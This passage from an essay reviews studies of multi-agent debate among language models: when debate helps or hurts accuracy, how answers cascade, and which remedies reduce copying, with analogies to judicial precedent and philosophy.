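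*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared a vote on AI models' first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. Hadfield is the legal scholar who had doubted that judges could learn enough from the cases they see. The team formed ten groups from three small models, GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On common-sense questions, all ten groups did worse after debating. On school maths, six improved and four got worse. On exam questions in many subjects, the accuracy of a group with one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%, while that of a group with one of each model rose from 58% to 63%. Across the experiment, more answers changed from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

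Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, got much better results with logic puzzles. Each character in a puzzle is a knight who always tells the truth, a knave who always lies, or a spy who may do either, and the models have to work out who is who. Groups of three models solved 17% of the four-character puzzles before debating and 69% afterwards. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3% to 36%. Groups that began without a clear majority tended to be more accurate at the end.

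The most likely reason for the difference is that a model can check an argument about a logic puzzle against the characters' statements, but has less to check in an argument about common sense. Philosophy probably falls between the two, since a philosopher can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises but not always whether the premises are true. Part of the gain may also have come from going through the puzzle again one character at a time, which the models could have done without debate.

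Other studies counted how often a debate corrects an error or spreads one. *SLMJury* (2026) used small models as judges and had them debate their verdicts. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), some models received false information before the debate.

| Study | Event | How often |
|---|---|---|
| *SLMJury* | The models disagree at first, and one that was right changes to a wrong answer | 35–40% |
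| Wu and colleagues, two stronger models | A model in a wrong majority ends up right | 30% and 34% |
| Wu and colleagues, a weaker model | A model in a wrong majority ends up right | 4% |
| *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems* | A misinformed model that starts out wrong ends up right | 10–36% |

The tasks and models differ too much to combine these figures. But models in a wrong majority usually stayed wrong in the logic puzzles, and so did misinformed models that started out wrong. Having more peers without the false information clearly helped only one of the three misinformed models, Llama-3.3, whose correction rate rose from 15% with two such peers to 36% with four.

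*M3MAD-Bench* (2026) classified 100 failed debates between models by hand. In 65 of them, the models had reinforced one another's mistaken assumptions. In another 17, a model had given the correct answer, but the procedure for choosing the final answer did not select it.

### Agreement that looks like confirmation

A model that answers again after a debate has also had more time to think. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, controlled for this by giving the same models the same number of rounds to reconsider their answers privately. They tested three small models on 2,400 questions, with three copies of one model in each debate.

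For two of the models, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a vote on the first answers. The gain for the third model was smaller and may have been due to chance. All three copies agreed on a wrong answer 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debating than after reflecting privately. In longer debates, three copies eventually provided about as much independent evidence as one. Someone who counts agreement among three copies after a debate as three separate opinions will therefore be too confident.

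To test when a model's answer changed, the researchers also forced models that were about to change their answers to respond just after reading the others' messages, before writing any reasoning. For Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the changes had already happened by then, compared with 22% during private reflection. The reasons it wrote afterwards may explain the new answer without having produced it. This further weakens the protection against cascades that Talley saw in written opinions.

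A third of the 2,400 questions concerned values and moral judgment, so this experiment is closer to philosophy than the others. But the accuracy figures cover only questions with a reference answer. For the rest, Batra and colleagues could record that a model changed its position but could not determine whether it should have.

The order in which models respond in a debate also affects accuracy. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) had one stronger model debate two copies of a weaker one, taking turns for four rounds. They tested ten pairings of models on 798 multiple-choice questions. When the stronger model responded after the weaker ones, it had less influence and the group's final answers were less accurate. Only the first model answers without another model's response to draw on, so a weak opening argument can affect everything that follows, just as an early precedent from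 a careless court can affect later cases.

### An AI judge and a precedent

Unlike models in a debate, which can reject earlier answers, a judge may have to follow an earlier decision. In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Saran (2025) tested how a language model handles this constraint. They gave OpenAI's GPT-4o a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case that 31 US federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The case had four versions, which differed in whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision was consistent with precedent.

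Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions. The human judges seemed more easily swayed by "legally irrelevant" factors, according to the University of Chicago Law School article *AI Research From Eric Posner, Shivam Saran Featured in Washington Post*. The article adds that this could reflect the judges' fallibility or their wisdom. Posner and Saran evidently saw some wisdom in it, since *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) concludes that AI should support human judges without trying to reproduce everything they do.

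The experiment varied whether the lower court had followed precedent, not whether the precedent was good, so we can't tell whether GPT-4o would distinguish or overrule a bad precedent, as judges did with privity. It also used only one case and one model, and the model's decisions didn't become precedents for later cases. A better test of lock-in would give an AI judge a long series of cases under a rule that experts agree is bad, and let each decision bind the next.

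### What reduces copying

The best-supported remedy is to collect every model's answer before any of them sees another's. Hashemi and colleagues randomly split a group of listeners who had chosen independently, and the two halves recommended almost the same songs. Groups that could see the totals ended up with quite different favourites from one another.

Skipping the debate also doesn't seem to reduce accuracy much on most questions. *Minority Sentinel* cites work by Choi and colleagues, who found no significant difference between debating and answering independently when they combined the answers the same way. Logic puzzles may be an exception. The evidence that separate first answers prevent copying is fairly strong, because it comes from several tasks and many models. But separate first answers can't remove errors the models already share.

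Combining different models is meant to reduce those shared errors, but the results are mixed. On the HuggingFace leaderboard, Kim and colleagues found that coming from the same company raised a pair's agreement on wrong answers by about 7 percentage points, and sharing a basic design raised it by about 8. Avoiding both would still leave most of the agreement. In *SLMJury*, the best mixed group was right 84.5% of the time, while its strongest member alone was right 87.8%. Wu and colleagues found modest but consistent gains from mixing strong models. Variety therefore seems to help when all the models are good, but weak members can cancel the benefit.

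Schaeffer and colleagues found that changing the prompt reliably makes a model's open-ended answers more varied. This could help a philosopher who wants more objections to consider. But the added variety doesn't make the answers independent, because one model's arguments for ten positions can all rely on the same mistaken assumption.

Some researchers have tried to make models harder to sway. Wynn and colleagues told the models they would be rewarded only for correct answers, but this didn't significantly reduce the number that switched from right to wrong. Xu and colleagues had more success by instructing the stronger model to be less agreeable when it spoke last. It regained some of its influence, and the group became more accurate. The result held across ten pairings, but the method requires knowing which model is stronger, because a weaker model given the same instruction would be harder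 to correct.

Models could also give more weight to peers that have been right before. *Herd Behavior* (2025) found that copying depends mainly on how confident a model is in its own answer compared with its peers' answers. In Batra and colleagues' experiment, a stated track record influenced models more than professional status did, which is reassuring if the record is real. In philosophy, the record would have to come from questions with checkable answers, as in Carl Shulman's plan. These experiments didn't test whether a good record on such questions predicts good judgment on others.

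Scheduled re-examination has the least evidence behind it. In the nearest test, by Wu and colleagues, a second pass through the puzzles had no significant effect on accuracy. Batra and colleagues ran some debates for twelve rounds, and once the models had agreed, they tended to keep agreeing. But in both studies, the models that re-examined the question had also taken part in the first discussion. A fairer test would be to give the question to a new model that hasn't read the earlier answers, then compare its conclusion with the old one.
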